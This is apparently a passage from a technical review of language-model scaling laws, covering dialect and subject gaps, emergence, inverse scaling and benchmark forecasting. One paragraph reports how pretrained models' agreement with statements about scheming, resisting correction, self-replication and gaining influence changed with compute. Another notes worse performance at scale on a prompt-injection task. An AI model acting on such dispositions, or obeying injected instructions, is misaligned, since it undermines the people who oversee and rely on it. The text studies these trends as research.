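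Their formula also leaves out the floor, the part of the loss that no model can remove. Suppose two groups both have a removable loss of 1.0, but their floors are 1.0 and 1.2. Halving the removable loss lowers their total losses from 2.0 and 2.2 to 1.5 and 1.7, so the ratio rises from 1.10 to 1.13 even though the model has learned equally well about both. The relative gap can therefore widen simply because one group's text is harder to predict.

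### Subjects, dialects and risks

Held and colleagues trained 255 models with 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP, 85 on each of three collections of text. CommonPile contains openly licensed material, DCLM is filtered web text, and Nemotron-CC mixes web text with machine-written paraphrases. At each compute budget, they tried several model sizes and used the best. The largest budget was thousands of times smaller than the compute used for Chinchilla.

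For academic subjects they used the questions in MMLU, with science and mathematics (STEM) as the baseline. The other subjects started behind and caught up:

| Training text | Humanities, behind STEM | Social sciences, behind STEM | Miscellaneous, behind STEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonPile | 29% → 5% or less | 16% → 5% or less | 19% → 5% or less |
| DCLM | 21% → 12% | 8% → 2% | 4% → level |
| Nemotron-CC | 21% → 4% | 9% → level | 8% → level |

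As compute increased, loss fell on every dialect of English tested, but at different rates. The researchers used written texts from the International Corpus of English, which has about a million words per country, and compared each country with the United States. With every tenfold increase in compute, Canadian English caught up with American English by 0.3 to 0.5%, while Nigerian English fell behind by 0.3 to 0.8% and Sri Lankan English by 0.5 to 0.9%. Singaporean English hardly moved relative to American English. Ranking dialects by their loss in small models can therefore give the wrong order for larger ones. In the models trained on DCLM text, the order of Canadian and Sri Lankan English reversed at about 3 × 10^19 FLOP.

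Across ten varieties of English, the rate of catching up correlated at more than 0.8 with the number of English speakers online in each country when the corpus was collected. Ten countries is a small sample, and the number of speakers online probably correlates with other factors, such as how closely a country's written English resembles American English. Still, the result fits the simple explanation that models improve faster on the kinds of text that are more common in their training data.

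Increasing model size alone changed the gaps in much the same way, but training a small model on more text left them almost constant. This is some evidence against floors explaining the dialect results, because a higher floor should make the ratio rise whenever the loss falls, whatever the cause.

The third test used 154 sets of questions about potentially dangerous AI behaviour, which a language model wrote for the AI company Anthropic. It measured the average probability that a model gave to the risky answer. This probability rose with compute for questions about self-improvement, gaining influence and self-replication. For scheming (pursuing hidden aims) and incorrigibility (resisting correction), it stayed level or fell, by at most 0.4 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute. The models were small and had only been pretrained, and agreeing with a statement is different from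 acting on it, so the result is weak evidence about whether a current model would scheme. It does show that a single average over all the risk questions would have combined rising and falling trends.

### Can an average hide a community's losses?

In *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale*, Diaz and Madaio (2023) argue that a scaling law may hold for the measured metric but not for everyone who uses the model. A metric reflects the people whose data went into the test. As data sets grow, they include more communities, which may want different and even incompatible things from a model. The risk that one metric misrepresents some of these communities therefore grows with scale.

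The argument's more modest claim is that an average can improve while a small community loses out. This is possible because a small group has little weight in the average, just as a higher loss on code would hardly change the average over Hoffmann and colleagues' training mix. It didn't happen in the data from Held and colleagues, where every dialect improved, though some more slowly than others, and the gaps between academic subjects mostly closed. Zhong and colleagues found real declines on some questions, but nothing links those questions to any community.

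Diaz and Madaio cite cases in which results got worse with scale. In a 2024 study by Birhane and colleagues, for example, models trained on a larger image collection were more likely to label Black people's faces as criminal, a harm that a better average score would not offset.

Diaz and Madaio make a bolder claim than that groups get unequal scores on a fixed test. They argue that the metrics themselves may not measure what matters to some communities. For example, they point out that common measures of fairness come from American discrimination law and miss caste, which matters a great deal in India. The dialect results can't test this claim, since they use the same measure, prediction loss, for everyone. A Nigerian reader might care much more about whether a model understands local institutions than about how well it predicts Nigerian prose.

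The weakest step in the argument is the one from more communities to worse service. Having more communities makes it more likely that two of them will disagree, but that doesn't mean the model gets worse for any of them. Most scaling studies also keep the test fixed while the training data grows, so the argument applies better to a product that is gaining users than to a published scaling curve. To test it properly, researchers would ask several communities to define a good answer, then fit a separate curve for each definition.

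### Predicting single answers

An average score doesn't help us choose which questions to trust a model with. If we know only that the model gets 80% of a benchmark right, our best forecast for every question is 80%. Researchers have tried to improve on this forecast by using features of the question. *PIE* (2025), a paper on estimating the quality of free-form answers, distinguishes between judging an answer the model has already given and the harder task of predicting success before there is any answer.

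In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of social science or understanding of other people's beliefs. Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or more". A language model used the scales to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and also rated how hard each answer is to guess. The researchers then ran 15 models on the questions and trained a simple statistical predictor for each model to estimate from the ratings whether it would succeed.

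They scored the predictors by AUROC, the chance that a predictor rates the model as more likely to answer correctly on a question it got right than on one it got wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5, and so does predicting the benchmark average for every question.

| Questions to predict | From the demand ratings | From a language model fine-tuned on the question text |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 |
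| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 |

Single answers are partly predictable, and the ratings help most on unfamiliar material. But in the last row, the predictor still ranked one pair in four in the wrong order, and it did worse there on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. For OpenAI's o1, the strongest of the 15 models, AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues suggest that their benchmarks had too few questions hard enough for the best models. That problem will be worse for the much stronger models released since.

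Each predictor also learned from thousands of answers given by the model it was predicting. That is fine for deciding when to rely on an existing model, but to forecast an untrained model's answers, we'd first have to forecast its abilities on each scale. We can't do that from size alone. Zhou and colleagues found that knowledge depended mostly on size, but that training models to reason step by step improved logic, mathematics and social understanding, even in fairly small models. Most abilities barely rose between the two largest Llama models, which have 90 and 405 billion parameters.

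## Why some tasks leave the trend

Developers mostly want to know how well a model will do particular jobs, but a scaling law predicts its average loss over a large body of text. For a lower loss to raise a task score, the model has to improve on the tokens the task depends on, which are a tiny share of that text, and a scoring rule then has to convert the model's probabilities into a score. A task can leave the trend at either step. The model may improve suddenly, or get worse, on those tokens, or it may improve smoothly under a scoring rule that makes the improvement look sudden.

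### The claim that abilities emerge

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models don't have it and larger ones do. As training compute increases, scores stay near chance and then rise sharply. They collected dozens of examples from published results. On short arithmetic problems, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute and then jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. On MMLU, models trained with about 10^22 FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP did much better.

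A task that leaves the trend is easy to misjudge. In Word in Context, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model, given one worked example, scored no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the network's design might be the reason. Google's PaLM, trained with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, later beat chance without the redesign they had proposed.

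Wei, Tay and colleagues thought these thresholds could shift, since better training data might give a smaller model the same ability. But they claimed that nobody could have predicted the jumps by extrapolating from smaller models. If they are right, a developer could train a model with a dangerous ability without any warning from smaller models.

### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), replied that the jumps came mostly from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right, a rule called exact match. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, then

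probability of an exact match = p^10 = e^(−10 × loss per token)

The second form follows because the loss on a token is −ln p.

| Probability of getting each token right | Loss per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 82% |

From the first row to the second, the loss falls by 0.47, while exact match gains only 11 points. From the second row to the last, the loss falls by just 0.20, but exact match gains 71 points. Someone who looked only at the last column would think the model had suddenly learned the task.

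A short test exaggerates the effect. A model with p = 0.6 gets 0.6% of the answers entirely right, so on a test of 100 questions it would score zero more than half the time and seem to have no ability.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested this by having GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. They kept the models' answers and changed only the scoring. Accuracy rose sharply with size when the answer had four or five digits, but the number of tokens that would have to change to correct the answer fell smoothly. When they generated more test questions, they found that even the smallest models were better than chance. Accuracy also fell with the length of the answer roughly as the formula predicts, although they acknowledge that errors on different tokens aren't independent.

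"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks that supplied many of the original examples. Two all-or-nothing scoring rules, exact match and choosing the right option in a multiple-choice question, accounted for more than 92% of the claimed cases of emergence. The significance of this figure depends on how many BIG-Bench results use those two rules. A more direct test rescored the LaMDA models' answers, which were public. The jumps disappeared when the multiple-choice mark was replaced with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth.

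### What the scoring rule leaves unexplained

The reply is convincing about arithmetic, but the jump still matters. Someone who needs a correct sum can't use one with a single wrong digit, so for them the model goes from useless to useful over a short range of scale. If the loss on the relevant tokens falls predictably, though, a developer can forecast the jump by estimating when exact match will rise.

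In their original paper, Wei, Tay and colleagues had called this account "at best an incomplete explanation", because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer improved while the score stayed flat, but they could not predict from the loss at what scale the score would start to rise.

Multiple-choice marking is also all-or-nothing, as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo point out, but this explains a jump on one question more easily than a jump on a whole test. The mark for one question flips when the model gives the correct option a higher probability than the others. The average over a test jumps only if many questions flip at about the same scale, perhaps because they depend on the same skill.

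Some thresholds can't be caused by the way a task is scored. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) studies an artificial retrieval problem that a network can solve only if it has enough layers, the successive stages of computation that turn its input into its output. Harder versions of the problem require more layers. The paper calls this a very strong counterargument to the mirage claim. The result proves that some abilities require a minimum model size, but not that this explains the jumps on BIG-Bench.

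By 2025 the debate had moved somewhat from both original positions. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that continuous scores smooth out some jumps but not others, including cases where runs with the same recipe split into two groups.

### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Changing the scoring rule can make a curve smooth without making it predictable. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) followed individual questions from 12 multiple-choice benchmarks through each step of the scoring. They used models from five families, with up to 13 billion parameters, including partly trained versions.

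A standard multiple-choice test doesn't ask the model to write anything. The testing program reads off the probability that the model gives to each answer as a continuation of the question, and takes the most probable one as the model's choice. All four probabilities can be small, because the model also considers every other way the text might continue. An invented question shows what can go wrong:

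| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 2% | 6% |
| Probability of one tempting wrong answer | 1% | 8% |
| Probability of each of the other two answers | 1% | 1% |
| Correct answer's share of the four | 40% | 37.5% |
| Mark | Right | Wrong |

The larger model gives the correct answer three times the probability that the smaller model does, so its loss on that answer falls from 3.9 to 2.8. It still gets the question wrong, because the probability of the tempting wrong answer has risen even more. To predict whether a model will answer correctly, we'd have to predict the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the right one.

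The researchers measured how much the link with training compute weakened by correlating each question's score with compute across the models in a family. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute on about 90% of the questions. After they divided the correct answer's probability by the total for the available answers, only 40% of the questions had a correlation that high. Converting these shares to right-or-wrong scores lowered the correlations further. Using the Brier score made little difference, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers. It had removed the jumps in LaMDA's scores in 2023, but here it could not restore the correlation with compute.

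Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues argue that these fluctuations don't cancel out over a whole benchmark the way random errors do in an average. If probability moves from one wrong answer to another, the mark changes only if one of them was close to beating the correct answer, and nothing ensures an opposite change on another question. The average probability of wrong answers doesn't help much in predicting the mark, which depends on the most probable wrong answer to each question.

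One group of researchers suggests fitting a separate trend to the probability of each wrong answer. On several benchmarks, the probabilities of right and wrong answers tend to rise together as compute increases, perhaps because larger models better recognise what sort of phrase belongs in an answer. But for any given probability of the correct answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by many orders of magnitude. The researchers left open whether such trends could be extrapolated accurately.

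### How often tasks follow the trend

Examples of emergence don't show how common irregular tasks are, since researchers collect them for being irregular. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, therefore went back to all 46 tasks on which Gadre and colleagues had tested their models. A task counted as predictable if its score lay close to a straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of the pretraining loss. Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) passed. The other 28 fell into five groups:

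- inverse: the score got worse as the loss improved
- nonmonotonic: the score changed direction at least once
- noisy: the score improved, but with a lot of scatter
- trendless: the score showed no clear relation to the loss
- breakthrough: the score followed an S-shaped curve, with a flat stretch before a steep rise

This doesn't contradict Gadre and colleagues' accurate prediction of an average over 17 selected tasks, but it does show how much the selection matters.

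The trend can also depend on the text used to measure the loss. Developers who compare models trained on different data need a common text, called validation text. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on two text collections, C4 and RedPajama, on a test of answering questions in a conversation (CoQA). At a given loss, the RedPajama models seemed to do better when the loss was measured on C4 text, but the C4 models seemed to do better when it was measured on computer code in 100 programming languages. The models and their CoQA scores were the same in both comparisons.

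A likely reason is that RedPajama contains much more code than C4. A model trained on C4 must be better in general to reach the same loss on code as one trained on RedPajama, so it does better on a conversation test when their code losses are equal. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending to a passage, the two curves coincided when the validation text was C4 and separated when it was code.

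The same task can also behave differently in two studies. Ten tasks appeared both in Gadre and colleagues' work and in a 2025 study by Magnusson and colleagues:

| Task | Gadre and colleagues' models | Magnusson and colleagues' models |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | Changed direction | Clean trend |
| BoolQ | Visible trend | No trend |
| MMLU | Improved | Improved, with a different shape and amount of noise |

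An irregular curve can come from the test or the choice of models as well as from how a model learns, which explains some of these differences. The first study's version of CommonsenseQA had fewer answer choices. On BoolQ, the second study's models covered too narrow a range of losses for a trend to show. Lourie, Hu and Cho left out another task because one version of the testing software had an incorrect answer key.

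The 39% figure comes from 46 tasks and a set of fairly small models, so we shouldn't read it as the share of all tasks that are predictable. Performance that shows no trend below 7 billion parameters may improve steadily above that. Lourie, Hu and Cho also relied on data from two existing projects, which may share biases they missed. They describe their result as a limit of current practice that better techniques might overcome.

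More careful tuning may be one such technique. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters and varied training settings such as the learning rate. With 4 combinations of settings at each size, they found no scaling law, but with 256 they found an accurate one. Small models are especially sensitive to these settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Badly tuned small models could therefore make a regular trend look irregular.

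But that experiment was about pretraining loss, and the same paper concludes that well-chosen scoring rules reduce but don't eliminate the irregularity of task scores. It also cites a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even if their sizes and architectures differ. If so, the reversal on CoQA mainly shows the risk of comparing models trained on different data. A developer who keeps the data fixed can still use loss to measure progress, but may not know which abilities a lower loss will bring.

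### When larger models do worse

Inverse scaling differs from the other irregularities because a better language model does worse at the task. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports on a public contest to find such tasks. The organizers tested 99 submissions on models trained with 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP, including private models that the contestants could not have used to choose their questions. Eleven submissions won third prizes, and none met the criteria for a higher one. The contest shows that inverse scaling exists across many model families, but not how common it is, because contestants were deliberately looking for examples.

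Mistakes in the answer keys don't explain the results, because human checkers agreed with at least 98% of the answers in every winning task. McKenzie and colleagues suggest four causes:

| Suspected cause | Example of a winning task |
|---|---|
| Memorised text outweighs the instructions | Repeat a sentence exactly, including its spelling mistake |
| The model imitates faulty reasoning in its training text | Conclude from "if P then Q" and "not Q" that P is false |
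| The model does an easier task that resembles the real one | Answer questions with an added "not" |
| The examples in the prompt are correct but misleading | Judge whether a bet was worth taking (hindsight neglect) |

In hindsight neglect, the right answer depends on what a bet is worth on average. A bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $5 loses $89.50 on average, so nobody should take it, even if one player wins. But in all the examples in the prompt, the good bets win and the bad bets lose. "Say yes if the player won" therefore fits every example as well as the correct rule does, but the two rules give different answers to the final question.

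*Agentic Large Language Models* describes models that started at about chance on this task and fell below it at around 10^22 FLOP. A model that had learned nothing would stay near 50%, so models that consistently do worse must have learned something, probably the wrong rule.

Many of these trends later reversed in larger models. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested PaLM models on the eleven winning tasks. The largest model used about five times as much training compute as any in the contest. Four tasks still showed inverse scaling, six were U-shaped, with scores that fell and then rose as models grew, and one improved throughout. The researchers tentatively suggest that small models can do neither the real task nor the tempting easier one, medium-sized models can do only the easier one, and large models can tell the two apart.

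Hindsight neglect was one of the six. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 also showed the model reversing the downward trend on this task. But a reversal doesn't mean that a model has solved the task. Wei, Kim and colleagues note that the largest PaLM model often did no better than the smallest. They had only four sizes, so the evidence for some of the upturns comes from a single large model. In an example from McKenzie and colleagues, GPT-4 was told to repeat a text but still corrected a spelling mistake in it. Performance can also improve with scale and then decline, as it did on the contest's prompt injection task, where a model should ignore instructions hidden in later text.

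TruthfulQA is a benchmark of questions that many people get wrong. Researchers have described its scaling as inverse, emergent and U-shaped, depending on which models they included. *Emergent inabilities?* (2023) cites it as a case of inverse scaling because larger models were more likely to repeat popular misconceptions. Wei, Tay and colleagues list it as an emergent ability because the largest Gopher model suddenly beat chance by more than 20 points. Wei, Kim and colleagues call it U-shaped.

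The prompt also affects how performance changes with scale. Adding a single worked example made PaLM's four remaining inverse trends flat or U-shaped. With chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, performance on several of the tasks improved steadily with scale.

Recent evidence is harder to interpret. In 2025, Lourie, Hu and Cho found inverse scaling on ordinary benchmarks, so the effect isn't confined to questions written to trick a model. In 2026, Saxena and colleagues retested the 375 cases in which a smaller image-and-text model had beaten a larger one from the same family by at least five questions, and had both models reason step by step. The smaller model still led by at least five questions in 96 cases, the lead reversed in 101, and the median lead fell from eight questions to zero.

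Saxena and colleagues tested whether poor reasoning caused the larger models' errors, and this result gives that explanation some support. But they had selected the 375 cases for a large lead, so, as with Hakim's problems, selection alone could explain some of the shrinkage. More leads reversed than survived, so many of the original cases may have been due to chance or wording. The 96 cases where the lead survived are better candidates for real inverse scaling, but confirming this would still require testing them on new questions.

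### Does a gain at one scale predict the next?

*Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, tested whether the tasks that gain most from one increase in scale also gain most from the next, as they should if some tasks are easier to improve than others. It used published results for Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM to compare each task's gain from a small model to a medium one with its gain from the medium model to a large one. The correlation was almost always close to zero. For PaLM, the gains from 8 to 62 billion parameters explained only 4% of the variance in the gains from 62 to 540 billion.

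Several commenters attributed the deviations from the trend to noise. Many MMLU subjects have only around 100 questions, and the smaller models scored near chance on them, so differences in gains between subjects were largely luck. One commenter added that results on 62 tasks aren't 62 independent observations when they all come from the same few training runs.

The author replied that noise should make the correlation negative, not zero. This is regression to the mean. The medium model's score counts towards both gains, with opposite signs. If it happens to be 5 points too high, the first gain looks 5 points too large and the second 5 points too small. If the errors in the three scores are independent and have variance v, then

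covariance of the measured gains = covariance of the true gains − v

With no true differences between the tasks' gains, the correlation would be −0.5. The smallest Gopher models did in fact show a negative correlation.

But by the same formula, a correlation of zero is evidence of some persistence, as another commenter pointed out, because the true gains must have a positive covariance to offset the noise. Suppose that each task's true gain is the same at both steps, and that these gains vary across tasks with a standard deviation of 5 points. Suppose also that each score has a standard error of 5 points, as it would for a model scoring about 50% on a 100-question test. The covariance of the measured gains is then 25 − 25 = 0, so the measured correlation is zero even though the first true gain predicts the second perfectly. With 10,000 questions per task, the measured correlation would be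 about 0.97.

The author considered this possibility but thought the two effects were unlikely to cancel every time. That is a reasonable objection, but the cancellation wasn't exact, since the correlations ranged from negative for the smallest models to slightly positive for PaLM. Another possible cause, besides noise, is that each task follows an S-shaped curve, so one that has just improved quickly may be about to level off, while one that has barely moved may be about to take off. The author tried to allow for this by converting the scores to log-odds, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%, and still found no correlation for Gopher. However, the conversion only accounts for tasks that level off near those extremes.

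Zhong and colleagues dealt with the same problem for single questions by comparing only those on which the medium model did about equally well. For whole tasks, a simple improvement would be to measure the first gain on one half of each test and the second gain on the other half. The medium model's luck with the questions would then no longer push the two gains in opposite directions, but luck in its training run still would. Removing that would require a second medium model trained with a different seed.

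## How well one task's score can be predicted before training

Studies of irregular scaling mostly use whatever models are available. Developers planning a large run are better placed to predict its scores, because they can train the small models themselves and keep the recipe the same at every size. Several teams have reported forecasts within about two percentage points of a large model's score on individual benchmarks.

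A successful prediction is weaker evidence that a method works if the researchers kept only the tasks that looked predictable, changed the training recipe between the small runs and the large one, or already knew the large model's score when they chose the method. The gap in compute also matters, because it is much easier to predict a score at ten times the compute of the small runs than at a thousand times.

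### GPT-4 and HumanEval

OpenAI made the best-known forecasts of this kind for GPT-4. It accurately predicted the model's final loss on a private collection of code, using runs with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It also predicted how well GPT-4 would do on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, using runs with at most a thousandth of the compute.

A model can attempt a programming problem many times, and its pass rate is the share of attempts that pass the problem's tests. OpenAI fitted the formula

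−(average of ln(pass rate) over the problems) = α·C^(−k)

where C is training compute and α and k are constants. The left side behaves like a loss. It falls to zero as the model approaches solving every problem every time.

If a small model never solves a problem, though, its measured pass rate is zero and the logarithm is infinite. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The chart in its 2023 technical report shows a very accurate forecast for the third-easiest group, which has about 25 problems if the groups are equally sized. OpenAI reported that the forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

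OpenAI registered these forecasts before training finished, so nobody could adjust the method to fit the answer. Few later papers report forecasts registered this early. But a forecast for the 15 missing problems would have been the most useful, because those are the problems on which a large model might do something small models can't.

### Predicting the loss first

Most later forecasts have gone by way of the loss. In the first of two steps, researchers fit a scaling law, such as Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, to the small models' loss on the task (usually the average loss on the correct answers) and extend it to the large model. In the second step, they fit an S-shaped curve that converts the loss into a score:

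score = g + (m − g) / (1 + e^(k(L − h)))

Here L is the loss on the task, g is the score from guessing, m is the highest score a model can reach, h is the loss at which the score is halfway between g and m, and k sets how steep the curve is.

The trouble is that the second step can magnify an error from the first. Take an invented four-option test with g = 25%, m = 95%, h = 1.0 and k = 10, and suppose that the forecast of the loss is 0.04 too high:

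| Actual loss | Actual score | Predicted score | Miss, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 26.3% | 25.8% | 0.4 |
| 1.2 | 33.3% | 30.8% | 2.5 |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 53.1% | 6.9 |
| 0.8 | 86.7% | 83.2% | 3.4 |
| 0.6 | 93.7% | 93.1% | 0.6 |

The error in the predicted score is roughly the error in the loss multiplied by the slope of the curve. The slope is greatest halfway up, where it equals k(m − g)/4. In this example that is 1.75, so each 0.01 of error in the loss changes the predicted score by about 1.75 points. An error of 0.04 in a loss of 1.0 is a reasonable forecast, since Choshen and colleagues' best predictions of pretraining loss were typically off by 4%.

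The second curve is also uncertain, because researchers have to fit it to small models whose scores may not have started to rise. Suppose all the small models in the example have losses of 1.2 or more, so none scores above 33%. Moving h from 1.00 to 0.95 changes their scores by 3 points at most, which is easy to miss on a short test. But the same change lowers the forecast for a model with a loss of 1.0 from 60% to 51%. If the loss forecast is also 0.04 too high, the prediction falls to 45%, which is 15 points too low.

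Meta used the two steps in 2024 for Llama 3, as Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) describe in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. On the science test ARC Challenge, Meta's forecast spanned about four orders of magnitude of compute and was only slightly below the largest model's actual score. It extrapolated further than OpenAI's forecast on HumanEval, but covered only one benchmark. Meta also used older Llama 2 models, which had a different training mix, to fit the second curve, so the training recipe varied between models.

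Bhagia and colleagues tested the method more broadly in 2024. They trained a "ladder" of small models with 1% of the compute used for their two targets, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion. They predicted both targets' accuracy to within 2 points on four tasks, but missed by an average of 6.9 points on four others. The average miss across all eight tasks was therefore up to about 4.5 points. The four harder-to-predict tasks often had scores that fluctuate a lot, which a developer could check on small models in advance. Using fewer ladder models to save compute tended to make the predictions worse.

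Gadre and colleagues used the loss on general text and predicted an average over tasks, with the formula

average error = ε − k·e^(−γL)

where ε, k and γ are fitted constants. They did much better on the average over 17 tasks than on single tasks, and simple statistics explains part of the difference. If the forecasts for 17 tasks each missed by 5 points in independent directions, the forecast for their average would typically miss by 5/√17, or about 1.2 points. Their rule for choosing the 17 tasks is one that a developer could apply before a large run, since it depends only on small models. But it excluded 29 of the 46 tasks, and it would exclude any ability that appears only in large models.

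*Scaling Laws for Predicting Downstream Performance in LLMs* has a similar restriction, because the second step of its method applies only once a task's score has begun to rise. The paper used models with up to 3 billion parameters to predict the scores of a 7-billion-parameter model with an error margin of 5% and those of a 13-billion-parameter model with a margin of 10%.

### Grouping questions by difficulty

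Even a perfect forecast of the average loss would not determine the score. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.1 on one question's answer and 3.0 on another's. It gives the first answer with probability 90% and the second with probability 5%, so it gets 48% right on average. If both questions had the average loss of 1.55, it would get only 21% right. The formula works much better for questions of similar difficulty.

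At ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, therefore made separate forecasts for groups of similar questions. They trained eight models with 122 million to 12 billion parameters and used them to predict the scores of a 70-billion-parameter model. The ratio of training tokens to computation per token was the same throughout. From their training figures, the target used about 27 times as much compute as the largest of the small models. The method has five steps:

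1. Have each small model answer every question 100 times, and record its pass rate. To reduce noise, repeat this on the saved versions from just before and just after, and average the three.
2. Leave out questions that every small model always fails. Group the others by how their pass rates change with model size, with at least ten questions in a group.
3. Fit a curve to each group's score y as a function of compute: y = g + (1 − g)·e^(−aC^(−b) − c), where a, b and c are fitted constants and c allows for a ceiling below 100%.
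4. Drop the groups whose curves hardly rise or level off too low, and extend the other curves to the large model.
5. Convert the predicted score on the remaining questions into a score on the whole benchmark, using a smooth curve fitted to the small models' results and to those of Qwen2-72B, a finished model from another developer.

Xu and colleagues also predicted the same target with the two-step method and with a single exponential curve from compute to score. The misses, in points, were:

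| Benchmark | Grouped questions | Two steps, through the loss | One curve from compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 2.68 | 9.39 | 4.00 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.79 | 6.95 | 3.86 |
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 0.47 | 2.33 | 0.64 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 1.97 | 5.81 | 0.68 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 2.42 | 5.52 | 1.75 |
| AGIEval (human exams) | 1.64 | 1.41 | 6.00 |
| DROP (reading) | 1.05 | 5.37 | 4.11 |
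| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 1.39 | 5.55 | 3.72 |
| Average | 1.55 | 5.29 | 3.10 |

The filtering is less of a problem here than in OpenAI's forecast, because the prediction still covers the whole benchmark. The groups kept in step 4 contained 94% of MMLU-Pro, 77% of MATH and only 53% of BBH, yet the prediction error was smallest on BBH. The researchers entirely excluded multiple-choice tests scored by comparing the probabilities of the options, a common kind of test, because they break the assumptions behind the prediction formula.

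Using Qwen2-72B matters more. Without it, the average error rises to 2.65 points and the largest to almost 5. Qwen2-72B is about the same size as the target, so its results show how a model of that strength does on the dropped questions. Copying its eight scores as the forecast would have given an average error of 2.62 points, about the same as the full method without Qwen2-72B and better than either rival method, though the forecaster would have had to know which model to copy. A developer training the strongest model in the world has no such model to use, so 2.65 points is the fairer estimate of the error in that case.

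It is also unclear whether the forecast was made without using the target model's results. Xu and colleagues state that they kept those results out of the grouping, but an appendix describes lists of nine pass rates per question, and there were only eight small models. The ninth could be the target's, or the number may be a slip. They also compared several ways of grouping the questions, and several cut-offs for dropping groups, by how well each predicted this same 70-billion-parameter model. An October 2025 version of the paper gave the average error as 1.36%, which suggests that they revised the analysis after they knew the target's results.

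The method did somewhat worse when the training recipe or architecture changed. Many developers finish pretraining with a phase of high-quality text and a falling learning rate. When Xu and colleagues put both the small models and the target through such a phase, the average error was 2.18 points. The forecast was 4.8 points too low for TriviaQA and 3.7 points too high for MATH. They also reused the groups to predict a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its parameters for each token. The average error for that model was 3.1 points, and the largest was 8.1, on MBPP.

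### One curve from compute to accuracy

Krajewski and colleagues, who work at Apple, dispute the view that downstream scores are too unreliable to predict. They skip the loss and fit a formula with two constants to each benchmark:

−ln Q = A/C^α

where Q is accuracy and C is training compute. This is close to OpenAI's formula for HumanEval, except that OpenAI took the logarithm for each problem before averaging. On multiple-choice tests they first rescale Q so that guessing counts as zero.

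The formula produces an S-shaped curve without any extra constants. If each tenfold increase in compute lowers −ln Q by 30%, a model that starts at 4% rises to 11%, 21%, 33%, 46%, 58% and 68%. The largest gain, about 13 points, comes in the middle, between 33% and 46%.

They ran 130 experiments on models with up to 17 billion parameters. For the main test, they trained every model on the same mixture of web text, code and mathematics, used 20 training tokens per parameter, and fitted the curves to runs of 3 × 10^18 to 6 × 10^21 FLOP. They then predicted the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times more compute than the largest of these. Across 12 benchmarks, the predictions were off by an average of 2.0 points. The smallest error was 0.5 points, on the science test SciQ, and the largest was 5.6, on GSM8K. On LBPP, a programming test, the error was only 1.5 points, but that was 13% of the score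 because the models solved so few problems.

An average error of 2 points is sizeable for so short an extrapolation. On the illustrative curve above, 6.7 times the compute adds at most 11 points, so an error of 2 points would be almost a fifth of even the largest gain. A developer planning a run a hundred times larger than any so far would have to assume that the same two constants still hold.

A more flexible formula, which allows one change of slope, had an average miss of 2.5 points on the same runs, and each formula won on six of the 12 benchmarks. Krajewski and colleagues also extended their own formula to runs with different numbers of tokens per parameter:

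−ln Q = A/N^α + B/D^β

On held-out runs, with either the largest budgets or 160 tokens per parameter, it missed by 1.8 points on average.

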